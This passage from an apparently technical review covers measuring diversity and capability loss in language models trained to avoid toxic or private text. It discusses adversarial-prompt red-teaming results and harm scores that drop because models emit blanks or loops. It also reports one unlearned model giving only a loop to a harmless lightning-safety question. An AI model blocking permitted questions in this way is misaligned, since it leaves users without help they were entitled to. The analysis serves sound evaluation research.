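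Diversity can also vary a lot among ordinary prompts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the diversity of the open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks through its later training stages. After fine-tuning on reasoning examples, the model kept 54 percent of its original diversity on geometry problems but only 36 percent on school arithmetic.

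Harmful prompts further complicate the comparison because some of the baseline's variety consists of different insults, which nobody wants to preserve. Karouzos and colleagues faced the same problem with wrong answers, so they measured diversity both over all outputs and over correct ones only. On an instruction-following test, 83 percent of the lost diversity was also missing among correct outputs. On a set of programming problems, the figure was 38 percent, so most of the apparent loss was in the variety of wrong answers. A safety comparison can likewise measure diversity over acceptable outputs only, using the same number of them from each model.

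### How decoding settings hide and create differences

In the earlier example with token probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, top-p at 0.9 drops the third token. If that model is the baseline, top-p makes it identical to a filtered model that has lost the third token and gives the others 0.67 and 0.33. Without top-p, their entropies are 0.90 and 0.64. Top-p therefore hides the filter's effect, whether that was the benefit of removing a slur or the loss of a rare but harmless word. Very low temperatures also hide differences, because each model then gives nearly the same output every time.

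Comparing models at a single temperature can also make one look less diverse than it is. If a second model's raw scores are exactly twice the baseline's, its probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so it looks less varied and probably more fluent. At a temperature of 2, its probabilities exactly match the baseline's at a temperature of 1, so a user can restore the lost variety by changing that one setting.

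Giving every model the same sampling settings isn't enough to make a comparison fair. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at a temperature of 0.6 for control, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the original model. Models also respond differently to the same settings. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), top-p had no discernible effect on the diversity of stories, and temperature had a notable effect on only one model.

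### Temperature sweeps

The usual remedy comes from research on text GANs. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell its outputs from real text. From 2017, a series of papers reported that text GANs wrote better sentences than models with standard training, but most of the papers ignored diversity. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed in *Language GANs Falling Short* that just lowering the temperature of a standard model could beat the GANs on quality. They used an artificial task where a known program had generated the data, so they could compute quality exactly. Lower scores were better. Four GANs had scored between 6.91 and 8.74. The standard model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1, 5.50 at 0.4, and 4.58 at 0.001, where it repeated a single sequence.

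Measuring quality and diversity at a single temperature often doesn't show which model is better. The table gives BLEU-5 (overlap with real news, higher is better) and self-BLEU-5 (overlap among outputs, lower is better) for news text.

| Model | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Standard training, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

SeqGAN is more varied than LeakGAN, and LeakGAN is closer to real news, so neither is better overall. The standard model at temperature 0.8 beats LeakGAN on both measures but SeqGAN on only one. Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity as a curve. The standard model's curve was better than the GANs' curves along its whole length. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) reached the same conclusion, and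 *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) used the same temperature sweep to show that a new GAN had narrowed the gap.

There is also a theoretical argument for temperature. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) considers every distribution $Q$ with a given entropy and asks which one gives its samples the highest average log-probability under the model $P$. The answer is

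$$Q(x) \propto P(x)^{1/T},$$

which is temperature sampling applied to whole texts. In practice, programs apply the temperature to one token at a time, which is only an approximation. Caccia and colleagues note that it makes the beginnings of sentences less varied than they should be.

Later researchers have used sweeps to compare training methods on much larger models. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compares two forms of reinforcement learning at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Researchers also often use sweeps for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps. They do so because a model can get an artificially good perplexity score by collapsing its entropy, as *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) points out.

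*Control the Temperature* (2025) reduces each curve to one number, the area under it. This can hide the fact that two curves cross, where one model is better for careful writing and the other for varied writing. *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026) samples at 15 temperatures and compares models only over the range of entropy that both models reach, which avoids guessing how a curve would continue.

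BLEU alone is also not enough to measure quality, since Caccia and colleagues found that a standard model tuned to match real news on BLEU wrote sentences with little coherence. Diversity needs separate measures for wording and meaning, because the two can move in opposite directions. When Karouzos and colleagues compared stories from the original Olmo 3 with stories from its final reasoning version, expectation-adjusted distinct, which measures diversity of wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while mean embedding distance, which measures diversity of meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

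### What a higher temperature cannot restore

A temperature sweep can show whether a model has only become more confident or has lost something that a higher temperature doesn't restore. If raising the temperature moves the safer model onto the baseline's curve, the loss is reversible. If its curve stays below the baseline's, no tested temperature reverses the loss.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, explain why raising the temperature often fails to restore diversity. They measure recall, the share of real text that a model's outputs cover, and find that it typically rises with temperature, peaks and then falls. At most points only a few tokens are acceptable, but the model gives a tiny probability to every other token. Raising the temperature increases the combined probability of these unacceptable tokens, and the text breaks down before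 the model recovers much variety. For example, if 100 acceptable tokens share 99 percent of the probability equally at a temperature of 1, and 49,900 unacceptable ones equally share the other 1 percent, the unacceptable tokens get 6 percent at a temperature of 1.2 and 27 percent at 1.5.

### Matching the harm score

Developers can vary how strongly they train against harmful text by changing the filter's threshold $t$, the penalty's weight $\alpha$ or the number of updates. Comparing each method at its own best setting shows what a developer would release, but it confounds the effect of the method with the effect of how strongly it is applied. Suppose the strongest unlikelihood model has 1 percent of its outputs flagged and a Vendi score of 9, while the best filtered model has 2 percent flagged and a score of 16. Filtering looks far less damaging in this comparison, but the methods hardly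 differ at equal safety if a milder unlikelihood model with 2 percent flagged scores 15.

The simplest way to match models is to train models with each method at several strengths, save checkpoints during training, and compare checkpoints with the same harm score. Temperature also changes the harm score, so researchers should match the models at a stated temperature and report the harm score at the other temperatures.

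Kaleem used a version of this approach for forgetting, fixing a target band before the reported runs and taking the earliest checkpoint inside it. Checkpoints in the band had low accuracy on the forgotten facts, good accuracy on the others, and a perplexity no more than 1.2 times the original. Some methods never reached the band, which is itself a useful result. For a study of hidden costs, however, the band should cover only the harm score. A perplexity limit would admit only checkpoints with little damage and so remove part of what the study is meant to measure.

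Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, found that changing the training settings was too erratic and expensive a way to match models. They instead average the parameters from before and after training,

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + m\,\theta_{\text{after}},$$

and adjust $m$ between 0 and 1. They chose the largest $m$ that preserved most of the model's memory of other text, then compared how much unwanted text remained. In one test on Llama-2-7B, the score for unwanted text started at 0.77. After matching, it was still 0.70 with gradient ascent but only 0.11 with negative preference optimization. Before matching, gradient ascent had scored near zero, but it had wiped out the other text as well. A safety study could adjust $m$ until the harm scores agree and then compare diversity, although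 this tests a blend that nobody trained directly.

### A matched comparison from October 2026

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured text quality at matched toxicity, which few studies do. They trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo by reinforcement learning with a reward for non-toxic text. Their method estimates which of the model's own training samples hinder later learning, removes up to 10 percent of them and repeats the training. It therefore filters samples during reinforcement learning rather than documents before pretraining.

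Each model continued 200 toxic comments by 30 tokens each, sampling at temperature 1 without top-p truncation. A different classifier from the one that supplied the reward scored the toxicity of the continuations. The figures after ± are standard errors over three training runs.

| Measure | Filtered | Unfiltered | Gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 2.2 |
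| Seq-rep-4 | 0.0037 ± 0.0013 | 0.0046 ± 0.0010 | 0.5 |
| Median perplexity | 43.4 ± 2.6 | 50.5 ± 5.3 | 1.2 |

The last column divides each gap by its standard error, the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. For seq-rep-4, the gap is 0.0009 and its standard error is 0.0016, so repeating the experiment could easily reverse the order. The gap also reflects only a few repeats. Two hundred outputs of 30 tokens contain 5,400 four-token sequences, of which about 20 would be repeats for the filtered model and 25 for the other. These figures give no sign that filtering increased repetition, but the gap is too small to show a reduction.

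The distinct-2 result is stronger but not conclusive. With only three runs per method, the 95 percent interval for the gap of 0.07 extends about 2.8 standard errors each way, from −0.02 to 0.16. The experiment also used only toxic prompts and one temperature, and 30 tokens leave little room for a loop to develop. Liu, Tang and colleagues included a random-discard control in their robot and game experiments but not in this one.

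### Output length and sample size

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) notes that fine-tuning often makes a model's answers longer, so all models need the same token limit, and their outputs need to be truncated to the same length before scoring. Preventing models from stopping early would also equalise lengths, but it could cause repetitive loops that users would never see in normal use. Instead of truncating, *Diverse, not Short* (2025) keeps the full texts and ranks each one's diversity against other texts of the same length.

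Matching two models' harm scores can take thousands of outputs from each. If their true flagged shares are 1 and 2 percent, 1,000 independent outputs from each will often fail to tell them apart. With 4,000 each, the gap is nearly four times its standard error.

Outputs from the same prompt are not independent, however. Chen and colleagues ran 1,500 test conversations per model, 100 for each of 15 kinds of misbehaviour. When they allowed for similarity within each kind, their intervals became 2.6 to 3.3 times wider, and every apparent difference from the original model could have been chance. For groups of $k$ outputs with an average correlation $\rho$ within each group, the interval widens by a factor of

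$$\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

If each prompt has 100 outputs, a correlation of 0.08 between outputs from the same prompt makes the standard error about three times what it would be if the outputs were independent. Adding prompts therefore usually improves precision more than adding outputs per prompt.

A paired bootstrap works well for estimating the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores. The researcher draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all outputs from both models for each drawn prompt, recomputes the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) uses this method with 500 inputs and 10,000 repetitions to compare whole temperature curves. The researcher should compute diversity scores within each prompt and then average them. Pooling all the outputs would add exact copies whenever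 a prompt was drawn twice, which would make both models look more repetitive than they are.

This interval covers only the choice of prompts. A second training run with a different random seed might produce a noticeably different model, and measuring that variation requires more runs. In Kaleem's GPT-2 experiment, two runs of one method reached the target band and a third did not. Making many comparisons can also produce false positives. Five measures on three kinds of prompts at six temperatures make 90 tests, and four or five would appear significant at the 5 percent level by chance alone. Researchers can name one main comparison in advance or apply a correction, as the merging study does.

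### Tuning on the harm score alone

A developer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the lowest harm score may choose one that damages the model. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that raising the learning rate or the weight on unwanted text easily lowers the target score but often "breaks" the model.

Choosing the setting with the lowest measured share of flagged outputs favours lucky measurements. If the true share is 2 percent for each of 20 settings and the developer tests each on 1,000 outputs, the lowest measured share will typically be about 1.2 percent. Testing the chosen setting on fresh prompts removes this bias, and using a second classifier guards against settings that score well only because of the first one's errors.

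Unequal tuning effort distorts comparisons between methods in a similar way. Caccia and colleagues gave their own GAN 300 trials on each dataset and the standard model 50, which makes the standard model's win more convincing. A new safety method should get no more trials than the methods it is compared with. The rule for choosing among the trials should also limit damage, for example by picking the setting with the lowest harm score among those whose looping rate on ordinary prompts stays within a fixed margin of the baseline's. If diversity is the outcome under study, the rule should not include it, since a method tuned to protect one score will look better on that score than on others.

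## A worked comparison: six pretraining objectives

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues trained small language models from scratch with six objectives and measured their harm, ability, diversity and repetition. The models are more than a thousand times smaller than today's largest, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Still, the study compares filtering and unlikelihood training with standard training on the same data. The researchers found no serious loss of diversity or rise in repetition under any objective, but they did find damage to the models' abilities that did not show up in the diversity scores.

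### Three kinds of unwanted text

Every model used the GPT-2 small architecture, with 124 million parameters. Each trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the compute-optimal amount for that size under the scaling laws of the time. Korbak and colleagues repeated the comparison on three tasks, each with its own automatic scorer.

| Task | Training data | Scorer | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | Detoxify, sentence by sentence | Probability of toxicity |
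| Personal information | The same kind of documents | Scrubadub, sentence by sentence | Items found per character |
| Python style | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | pycodestyle, line by line | Style violations per character |

Scrubadub looks for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers, and for the names of people, places and organisations. The third task uses PEP8, the standard style guide for Python. Style violations are harmless, but this task shows how the objectives behave on a very different kind of unwanted text.

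The harm score averages 4,096 unprompted samples of up to 128 tokens, and the diversity scores use 2,048.

### Two reward-weighted methods

Besides standard training, filtering, conditional training and unlikelihood training, the study included two methods from reinforcement learning. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) trains on every passage but gives less weight to those with a low reward:

$$L_{\text{RWR}}(x) = \sum_i \log p(x^i \mid x^{<i})\; e^{R(x^i)/\beta}.$$

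The setting $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls. For the toxicity task, Korbak and colleagues set it to 1, so the weight ranges from 1 for a clean sentence to 0.37 for a highly toxic one. The model therefore still learns to imitate the worst sentences, at more than a third of the normal strength.

For the personal information task, $\beta$ was 10 and $R$ was minus the number of items of personal information per character. A 100-character sentence containing two names therefore has a reward of −0.02 and a weight of 0.998. If the published formula and setting are right, RWR on this task was almost the same as standard training.

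Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) uses the weight $e^{(R - V)/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward and $V$ is the model's running estimate of it. With $\beta = 1$, an insult with a reward of −0.95 gets a weight of 0.39 if it is unexpected, when $V$ is about −0.01. In the middle of a furious argument, where $V$ might already be −0.90, the same insult gets a weight of 0.95. AWR therefore does little to discourage abuse where it is expected.

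### Strict filters and a very low cut-off

The filter was much stricter than the harm filters described earlier. In an online discussion of the paper, Korbak and colleagues said that they kept the best-scoring 25 percent of documents and trained on them about four times. In conditional training, they gave the "good" label to only about the safest 5 percent of sentences. They did not say which task these figures describe, but toxicity seems likelier, because in the personal information task any sentence with no detected items got the "good" label.

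Korbak (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, which has a chapter on the study, points out an "unfortunate mismatch" between filtering and conditional training. Filtering worked on whole documents, while conditional training worked on single sentences. Filtering by sentence would have left the model to train on fragments, and it would have needed a further change to write complete documents. Any difference between the two methods could therefore come from the size of the text unit or the strictness of the cut-off rather than the objective.

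The paper gives the cut-off for unlikelihood training on toxicity as 0.00078, a positive number, although rewards on this task are never positive. It is presumably a toxicity probability with the minus sign dropped. In that case, the model was penalised for every word of any sentence that Detoxify rated even 0.1 percent likely to be toxic. If the 5 percent figure refers to toxicity, only one sentence in twenty scored below 0.00056, so many harmless sentences probably scored above 0.00078.

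The weight of the penalty, $\alpha$, was 1 on toxicity and personal information but only 0.01 on Python style.

### KL divergence from GPT-3

As their main measure of ability, Korbak and colleagues estimated how far each model's distribution was from that of GPT-3, a far larger OpenAI model from 2020. (For code, they used OpenAI's Codex.) They drew $N = 4{,}096$ texts of up to 64 tokens from GPT-3, at temperature 1 and without top-p truncation, and computed

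$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{GPT-3}} \,\|\, p) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_i)}{p(x_i)}.$$

A lower value means the model is closer to GPT-3. The comparison uses the same texts for every model, so the numerator never changes, and the ranking depends only on the probability each model gives to GPT-3's writing. This makes the measure close to perplexity on text written by GPT-3.

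Like perplexity on human text, divergence from GPT-3 rises when a model loses variety. It also rises when a model learns to avoid toxic text, because GPT-3 sometimes produces such text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this measure favours models with standard training for similar reasons.

Occasional loops raise the divergence much less. Suppose a model produces a loop one time in ten and otherwise writes as before. Every GPT-3 text keeps at least 90 percent of its former probability, so the divergence rises by at most $-\log 0.9$, or 0.11. In one plot for personal information, Korbak and colleagues show values of roughly 140 to 150. An increase of 0.11 would be too small to see there, even though a tenth of the model's output had become useless.

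Korbak and colleagues found by looking at examples that the measure did react to the most extreme repetition and loss of diversity. The two observations are compatible because training that ruins a model's writing usually ruins its predictions too.

### The gain in safety

All five alternatives to standard training lowered the harm score. The standard model's average toxicity score was 0.0141, and the conditional model's was about a thirteenth of that, at 0.0011. Over 4,096 samples, this is equivalent to about 58 certainly toxic samples for the standard model and between four and five for the conditional model. Part of the remaining score probably comes from the small toxicity probability that Detoxify assigns to harmless text.

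Conditional training offered the best balance between harm score and divergence from GPT-3. Filtering had the lowest or second-lowest harm score in every task, but the largest divergence on personal information and Python style. RWR and AWR reduced the harm score only slightly. Unlikelihood training reduced the harm score a lot on toxicity but only a little on the other two tasks.

Korbak and colleagues also tested the models with adversarial prompts, which OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote to draw out unwanted text. Each target model answered every prompt 512 times, and the most effective prompts served as examples for the next round. After ten rounds on toxicity, the unlikelihood model was by far the most robust. Replies to the most effective prompt against each model had an average toxicity of 0.96 for the standard model, 0.16 for the conditional model and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model.

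On personal information, by contrast, the unlikelihood model was less robust than every other model, including the standard one. Conditional training did far better on the average prompt, but not on the worst one. When prompted with a list of email addresses, the conditional model produced 0.058 items of personal information per character, compared with 0.036 for the standard model on the prompt that worked best against it.

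### What happened to diversity

On word entropy across samples and distinct tokens within them, the results for toxicity and personal information fell into two patterns:

| Objective | Diversity across samples | Repetition within samples |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood, RWR, AWR | About the same as standard training | Slightly more |
| Conditional training | Lower | Close to standard training |
| Filtering | Somewhat lower | Close to standard training |

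They concluded that in absolute terms no objective caused "significant degeneration or entropy collapse". This is direct evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that penalizing unwanted text or training on only a quarter of the available documents will make a model's ordinary writing collapse into loops or sameness.

The lower diversity under conditional training and filtering is unsurprising, because the models imitate a small part of the data, the safest 5 percent of sentences. In a post about the paper, Korbak and colleagues argue that conditioning on a preference "necessarily decreases the entropy" but still leaves a varied distribution. "Necessarily" is a little too strong, because entropy can rise when the excluded text was monotonous, as the earlier example with four topics showed.

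The study had no random-discard control, so the filtered model's loss of diversity could also come from its extra passes over a smaller collection.

The slight rise in repetition is harder to attribute to the unlikelihood penalty, because RWR and AWR showed it too and neither contains a penalty. On the toxicity task, all three methods also produced weaker models.

### Damage in the tests of ability

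Two tests measured ability separately from the divergence. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately for these tasks, with three restarts per task. The table shows the average over eight GLUE tasks and the score on one of them, SST-2, in which a model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

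| Objective | Toxicity: GLUE average | Toxicity: SST-2 | Personal information: GLUE average | Personal information: SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.1 | 89.0 | 72.1 | 90.0 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 88.5 | 72.5 | 88.9 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 87.2 | 71.4 | 87.6 |
| Unlikelihood training | 68.8 | 81.9 | 72.9 | 89.9 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 87.4 | 72.7 | 90.3 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 84.8 | 70.1 | 86.1 |

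On toxicity, the unlikelihood model resisted the adversary best, but it lost 3.3 points on the GLUE average. It was also much worse at predicting the end of an ordinary passage, with very low accuracy on LAMBADA. Its diversity score did not reflect these losses and was about equal to the standard model's.

A model with no pretraining averaged 53.4 on GLUE, so standard pretraining added 18.7 points, and the unlikelihood model lost about 18 percent of that gain. On SST-2, the model without pretraining scored 79.9. The unlikelihood model scored only 2 points higher, so it lost almost four-fifths of the benefit of pretraining on this task.

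The RWR model is an even clearer case of damage that did not show up in the diversity scores. On the GLUE average, it had lost about three-quarters of the benefit of pretraining, yet its samples were roughly as diverse as the standard model's and only slightly more repetitive. The likely cause is batch size. For RWR and AWR on toxicity, Korbak and colleagues used batches of 1,024 sequences, compared with 64 for the other methods. Because the amount of text was fixed, these two models received a sixteenth as many updates. On personal information, where all six methods used batches of 64, AWR did slightly better than standard training.

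The unlikelihood model did not have this disadvantage on toxicity, because it used the same batch size and learning rate as the standard model. The 3.3-point gap is also large compared with the spread between restarts (0.74 for the standard model and 0.39 for the unlikelihood model). On personal information, the unlikelihood model was 0.8 points ahead, but that is about the size of the spread, so it is not good evidence of an improvement.

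These restarts repeated only the fine-tuning, so they do not show how much a second pretraining run would differ. Two pairs of similar pretraining runs give a rough idea. The standard models for toxicity and personal information had the same settings and the same kind of documents, and both averaged 72.1. RWR on personal information, which should have been almost identical to standard training, averaged 70.1, with a spread of 2.3. The drop on toxicity is larger than either difference, but two comparisons are weak evidence of how much scores vary by chance.

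On Python code, the unlikelihood model was consistently the worst at solving HumanEval programming problems, even with $\alpha$ at 0.01. With 100 attempts per problem, only the filtered model matched the model from standard training.

### Why the penalty hurt on one task only

The low cut-off is the most natural explanation for the damage on toxicity. If the model was penalised for a large share of harmless sentences, it had less text to imitate and was pushed away from ordinary English as well as from insults. The Reddit model of Wang and colleagues also got slightly worse when the penalty covered sentences that were only possibly toxic.

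If this explanation is right, a developer could avoid the damage by penalising fewer sentences. The results on personal information are consistent with that. The penalty there had the same weight but applied only to sentences with at least one detected item, and the model's GLUE scores did not fall.

The penalty also achieved little on personal information, perhaps because names and phone numbers are hard to guess. The penalty is weak on improbable tokens, so it barely affects the digits of a phone number and acts mainly on the predictable words around them. That would explain the small gain, but not why the penalty did no visible harm to those predictable words.

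Alternatively, the toxicity penalty may have specifically damaged what the model had learned about hostile or negative language. The unlikelihood model did worse than any other on SST-2, which tests sentiment, including the RWR model, which was more than 10 points behind on the GLUE average. But the unlikelihood model also lost 7.1 points on a test of whether two sentences have similar meanings and 5.0 on one of logical inference, so the damage was not confined to sentiment, and both explanations may be partly right.

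The unlikelihood model may have done well against the adversary because harmful passages stayed in its training data, with a penalty on how they continued. This gave it practice in the situations the adversary created, few of which the filtered model had seen. But a reply that drifts into nonsense after an insulting prompt would also get a toxicity score near 0.008. Korbak and colleagues published the prompts and scores but not the replies, and they measured repetition only on unprompted samples.

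Unprompted samples provide very little information about those situations. The conditional model reduced the number of toxic samples from 58 to about five, which is a change in only 1.3 percent of the output. If a model replaced that 1.3 percent with loops, and the share of distinct tokens in those samples fell from 0.60 to 0.05, the average over all samples would fall by just 0.007. A stable average therefore suggests that the model's ordinary writing is intact, but it cannot show whether acceptable or broken text replaced the toxic samples.

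### Gaps in the diversity results

Korbak and colleagues chose $t$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each objective using both the harm score and the divergence from GPT-3. Extreme repetition and lost variety raise the divergence, so this selection would have excluded the worst settings before anyone measured diversity. The result therefore applies to reasonably well-tuned models, not models tuned on the harm score alone.

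The size of the effects is also uncertain. The paper shows diversity only as bars relative to standard training, without printed values, and Korbak repeats the account in the thesis chapter without adding numbers. Words such as "slightly" are the authors' reading of the bars. An appendix adds self-BLEU-5, also only as bars.

Neither the main text nor the appendix on diversity reports diversity results for Python code. The HumanEval results are a poor substitute because Pass@k does not measure variety. The omission matters more because code was also the task on which unlikelihood training did consistently worst.

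Korbak and colleagues also took standard models that had completed 50 or 90 percent of their training and switched them to each of the other objectives for the rest. This worked less well than using the objective from the start. On personal information, conditional training reached a harm score of 0.0013 when used throughout, 0.0018 when it began halfway, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. The study gives no diversity results for these fine-tuned models. Adding a penalty to a finished model is closer to this fine-tuning than to training from the start, so the reassuring result on diversity may not hold for developers who do so.

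### Larger models

Korbak and colleagues told a reader they were not sure whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters. They thought the steady improvement with more training data might be weak evidence that the methods would work in larger models. That argument concerns the harm score and gives no reason to expect diversity to behave the same way.

In their conclusion, Korbak and colleagues mention one follow-up at a much larger scale, in which Google's developers used control tokens, similar to the "good" and "bad" labels, in part of the training data for PaLM 2. Korbak and colleagues describe the results on toxicity as good. Wang and colleagues tested unlikelihood training on a model eight times as large but did not measure diversity.

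Repeating the original study would now take little compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training each model took about $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which a single modern GPU can perform in a few hours. Korbak and colleagues released their code and data, so a small research group could train models with each objective several times, try higher cut-offs for the unlikelihood penalty, and measure repetition in the replies to adversarial prompts.

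## Testing whether the harm score fell because the text got worse

Korbak and colleagues did not publish their unlikelihood model's replies to adversarial prompts, so readers can't check whether its low toxicity on those prompts is partly due to nonsensical replies. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, ran a comparable test with gradient ascent and published samples as well as scores, and most of the samples are blank or meaningless.

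### Blank answers and an unbroken loop

Yao and colleagues started with three Meta models that had no safety training: OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B. They used gradient ascent to lower the probability of harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. A KL penalty kept each model's predictions on ordinary factual questions close to those of the original model. In a second version, called "mismatch", they also trained the model to give unrelated, harmless answers to the harmful questions. The table shows results for 200 harmful questions from the training set. Diversity is the share of unique tokens in an answer.

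| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | None | 47% | 0.787 |
| OPT-1.3B | Gradient ascent | 1% | 0.118 |
| OPT-1.3B | Gradient ascent with mismatch | 6% | 0.832 |
| OPT-2.7B | None | 52.5% | 0.823 |
| OPT-2.7B | Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 0.206 |
| OPT-2.7B | Gradient ascent with mismatch | 3% | 0.275 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 54% | 0.355 |
| Llama 2 7B | Gradient ascent | 2% | 0.953 |
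| Llama 2 7B | Gradient ascent with mismatch | 1% | 0.240 |

The scores show that gradient ascent ruined the OPT models, and the samples show that it ruined Llama 2's answers too, even though Llama 2 scored as safer and far more varied. Six of the seven published answers to training questions contain the string "textt" repeated many times without spaces, and most contain almost nothing else. If the scoring program split the text at spaces, it would have counted the whole loop as one word that occurs once, which gives a perfect diversity of 1. Yao and colleagues also checked for meaningless text, but they looked only for answers in which one repeated character made up more than 80 percent of the text, so a loop of several letters passed.

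For OPT-1.3B, 13 of the 14 published answers to harmful questions are blank. The other names Poland as the country with the dumbest population. The mismatch version had a diversity of 0.832, slightly above the original model's, but ten of its 14 published answers are blank. Two more are single words, and two are off-topic sentences about the solar system and a supreme being. The definition of diversity doesn't specify how to count a blank answer.

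The fluency score was no better at detecting the loop. Yao and colleagues call it perplexity, but some scores are below 1, which is impossible for perplexity, so the scores are presumably logarithms. If so, Llama 2's answers had a perplexity of about 2.2 before gradient ascent and 3.6 after. Both are very low, and Yao and colleagues treat lower as better.

In a preliminary run on OPT-1.3B without the KL penalty, the model still wrote abusive replies after about 200 batches, although it already gave the harmful training answers very low probability. After about 1,000 batches, the three published replies were all blank, but by then the model was also answering ordinary questions with nonsense, such as "### Answer:" repeated several times.

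Harm scores can also fall because a model starts writing a different kind of text. As a comparison, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the original models on BookCorpus, a collection of novels, without penalising anything. The share of harmful answers from OPT-2.7B fell from 52.5 to 15 percent. When asked how to steal a neighbour's dog, this model produced scraps of dialogue between characters named Gabrian and Jess. It had largely stopped answering questions, without having learned anything about harm.

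### Is nonsense better than harm?

Yao and colleagues expected the nonsense and defend it. They argue that a developer who has examples of harmful answers but cannot afford to pay people to write good ones should first stop the harm. One harmful reply, they say, can destroy the trust built by hundreds of good ones. They call nonsense "the best we can do" when there are no examples of good answers.

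The argument is somewhat convincing. With the KL penalty, the models still answered most ordinary questions in sentences, although an automatic quality score fell for two of the three. They had learned to treat harmful questions differently. Someone who asks how to break into a friend's house loses nothing of value by getting a blank reply.

However, another experiment in the same paper undermines the premise that good answers are unavailable. Yao and colleagues replaced the random answers in the mismatch version with one sentence that takes almost no effort to write, "I can't assist it." OPT-1.3B then gave harmful answers to 1 percent of the training questions, the same as with plain gradient ascent, and its diversity was 0.864 instead of 0.118. Yao and colleagues also point out that a program could detect nonsensical answers and replace them with a standard refusal.

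The defence also works only if none of the questions deserved an answer. One of the "harmful" test questions asked how to reduce the risk of being struck by lightning. The original Llama 2 advised against standing under a tall tree, but after gradient ascent it produced only the loop. Another came from someone who had been hurt and wanted help getting revenge, and a sensible reply might have mattered to them.

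Yao and colleagues also claim that gradient ascent aligns models better than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chat models, in 2 percent of the computing time. On the training questions, 1 percent of answers were harmful after gradient ascent and 4 percent after RLHF. The difference is six answers out of 200, which could be chance. The RLHF model's answers were also far more diverse, with a diversity score of 0.868.

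### When safer models kept their variety

Other experiments reduced toxicity without such damage. In *CLICK*, Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) compared seven ways to make BlenderBot, a small chatbot from Meta, less toxic. Their prompts came from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each model gave 25 replies per prompt. In the table, toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one toxic reply, and distinct-2 is calculated over the 25 replies together.

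| Method | Toxicity | Distinct-2 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic text | 0.450 | 0.40 | 5.23 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.453 | 0.42 | 6.32 |
| Cringe | 0.437 | 0.42 | 9.06 |
| DExperts | 0.303 | 0.40 | 8.92 |
| GeDi | 0.187 | 0.14 | 7.10 |
| Director | 0.164 | 0.26 | 7.93 |
| CLICK | 0.084 | 0.49 | 6.48 |

Unlikelihood training produced replies that were no less toxic than those from fine-tuning on non-toxic text, and about as diverse. The comparison did not include an untreated model, so it does not show whether either method reduced toxicity or diversity.

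GeDi and Director, which adjust the probability of each next token during generation, had much lower toxicity but also the least varied replies. The lack of variety may explain part of their low toxicity, because toxicity here depends on the worst of 25 replies to each prompt. Suppose each reply has a 2.4 percent chance of being toxic. The chance of at least one toxic reply is about 45 percent if all 25 are independent, 11 percent if only five are independent and the rest are copies, and 2.4 percent if all 25 are the same. Repetition alone can therefore lower this measure, but it doesn't change the expected share of toxic replies among all replies.

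CLICK had the lowest toxicity and the highest distinct-2, so sameness cannot explain its result. It samples replies from the model itself and has a classifier label them. It then pairs each toxic reply $y^-$ with an acceptable reply $y^+$ that the model considered slightly less likely, and adds the penalty

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \gamma + \log p(y^-) - \log p(y^+)\bigr)$$

to standard training on non-toxic text. The penalty is zero once the acceptable reply's log-probability exceeds the toxic one's by the margin $\gamma$. Unlike unlikelihood training on a fixed collection of documents, CLICK therefore penalises text that the model itself would write, supplies an alternative, and stops pushing when the gap is large enough.

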